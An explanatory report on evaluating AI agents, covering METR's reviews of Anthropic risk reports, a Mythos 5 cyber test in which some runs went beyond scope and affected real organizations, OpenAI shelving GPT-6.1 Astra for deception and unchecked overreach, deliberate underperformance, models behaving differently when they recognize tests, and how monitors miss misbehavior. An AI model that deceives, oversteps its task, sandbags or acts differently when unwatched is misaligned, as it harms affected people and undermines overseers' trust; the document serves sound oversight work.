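In a test of ability, a pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, provided that the agent didn't cheat or know the answers beforehand. The opposite is true in a test of restraint.

Evaluators have trouble showing that an agent can't do something. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. A model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of stronger hidden abilities among its limitations.

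The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the same model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. These runs show that the behavior occurs, but the 95% confidence interval for its frequency, about 11% to 35%, applies only to that task without the usual safeguards.

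If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have supported only the claim that violations occur in fewer than about 7% of similar runs, and they would have provided no evidence about different tasks.

Health checks rarely test whether a system will avoid doing things it shouldn't. An engineer probes a web server to learn whether it can return a page, and has little reason to test whether it will email the customer list to a stranger, because the server's code has no function for doing that. An agent with an email tool and access to the list could send it. The probes in which the refund agent should decline to pay test for such restraint on a small scale, but they cover only the violations that the shop thought of.

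### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It cited limits to the models' hidden abilities, alignment tests, and safeguards such as monitoring.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

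METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, in a review of the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results. The tests had also missed some minor misbehavior. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

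In both reviews, METR's confidence came largely from evidence other than good behavior in tests. Confidence based on models' limited abilities will shrink as the models improve, even if they behave the same in tests.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 also relied mainly on what the developer supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own (METR, 2026).

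Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. This could especially help with the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, if the evaluators can compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its real work.

### The failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra that October as planned, because the model had fallen short of its safety standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision was presumably expensive, since OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar,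 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

This resembles a readiness check, since a failed test kept the model away from users. It was also a reasonable use of the evidence, because deception in a test is a failure of restraint that is hard to attribute to the model recognizing the test. A model that suspects it is being watched has more reason to behave well. The main exception is a model that treats the whole test as make-believe.

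OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a later version passes tests that an earlier one failed, the pass is weaker evidence than the failure, because a developer that knows which tests a model failed may train the next one, deliberately or not, to pass those particular tests.

### Real cases, unannounced tests and monitoring

Testers can make tests more like real work, hide the fact that they are testing, or watch the work itself.

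| Response | Training on the test | Different conditions | Recognition of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay recent real cases in a sandbox | Removes most of the problem | Removes much of it, but the sandbox still differs from the live system | Reduces it |
| Send unannounced tests through the live system | Removes it if the cases are new | Removes nearly all of it | Reduces it |
| Monitor real use | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise if monitoring covers all the work |

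Recent refund requests are hard to train on in advance and have the typos and missing details of real messages. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If one request in 2,000 comes from an organized fraudster, a sample of 500 has a 78% chance of including none. The shop has to write those cases itself, and a model is most likely to recognize invented cases as tests.

Unannounced tests, like mystery shoppers, make it harder for a vendor to give test requests special treatment. Such treatment may have nothing to do with the model's own behavior. To check whether the tests look like real requests, the shop could show another model 100 pairs, each with one real request and one test, and ask which is the test. A model that guessed at random would get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high means the tests still look different. A lower score doesn't show that the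 tests are indistinguishable from real requests, because the refund agent may notice something the other model missed.

Monitoring has the advantage of using the agent's real work as evidence. If it covers every action, the agent has no unwatched work in which to behave differently. OpenAI describes this kind of monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, covering full records of the agent's work, including its written reasoning.

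But monitors miss some misbehavior. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked another set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A wider search used a simple scan to pick 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious. According to URIBurner, monitors in METR's pilot study caught more than 80% of the misbehavior in artificial scenarios, but real misbehavior may be harder to catch.

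Even an imperfect monitor can support a strong claim about how an agent handles routine requests. If the monitor catches 80% of violations and finds none in 30,000 requests, the true violation rate is probably below one in 8,000, at 95% confidence. Monitoring doesn't show what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up, and it often detects a violation only after the harm is done. The monitor therefore has to be able to block irreversible actions.

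### Agents for which recognition matters little

A weather agent that can only look up forecasts could gain or damage almost nothing by behaving differently in a test. Its tester should still worry about contamination and unrealistic conditions, but can ignore whether the agent recognizes the test.

The refund agent's ability to recognize tests makes it only slightly less safe if a separate program blocks payments that break the shop's recorded rules, whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. If the agent recognizes a test, the test could still miss errors of judgment, such as believing too many false claims of damage. Staff who grade 50 real decisions a day would notice a large difference from the test results within about a week. The shop can afford the losses in the meantime, so it has little reason to pay for tests of the model's internal activity.

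For an agent that drafts contracts, the risk that it recognizes a test is probably smaller than the risk that the test is simpler than the real work. A lawyer's review of its actual drafts deals with both risks.

The problem is serious for an agent that can run code on a company's network, change other accounts' permissions or search for security flaws. One bad action can do lasting harm, and the situations that might lead to one are rare in ordinary work, so a sample of past tasks or a month of monitoring without incidents gives little evidence of how the agent would act in them. The operator needs limits that hold even if every test result is misleading, such as a network connection that reaches only approved systems.
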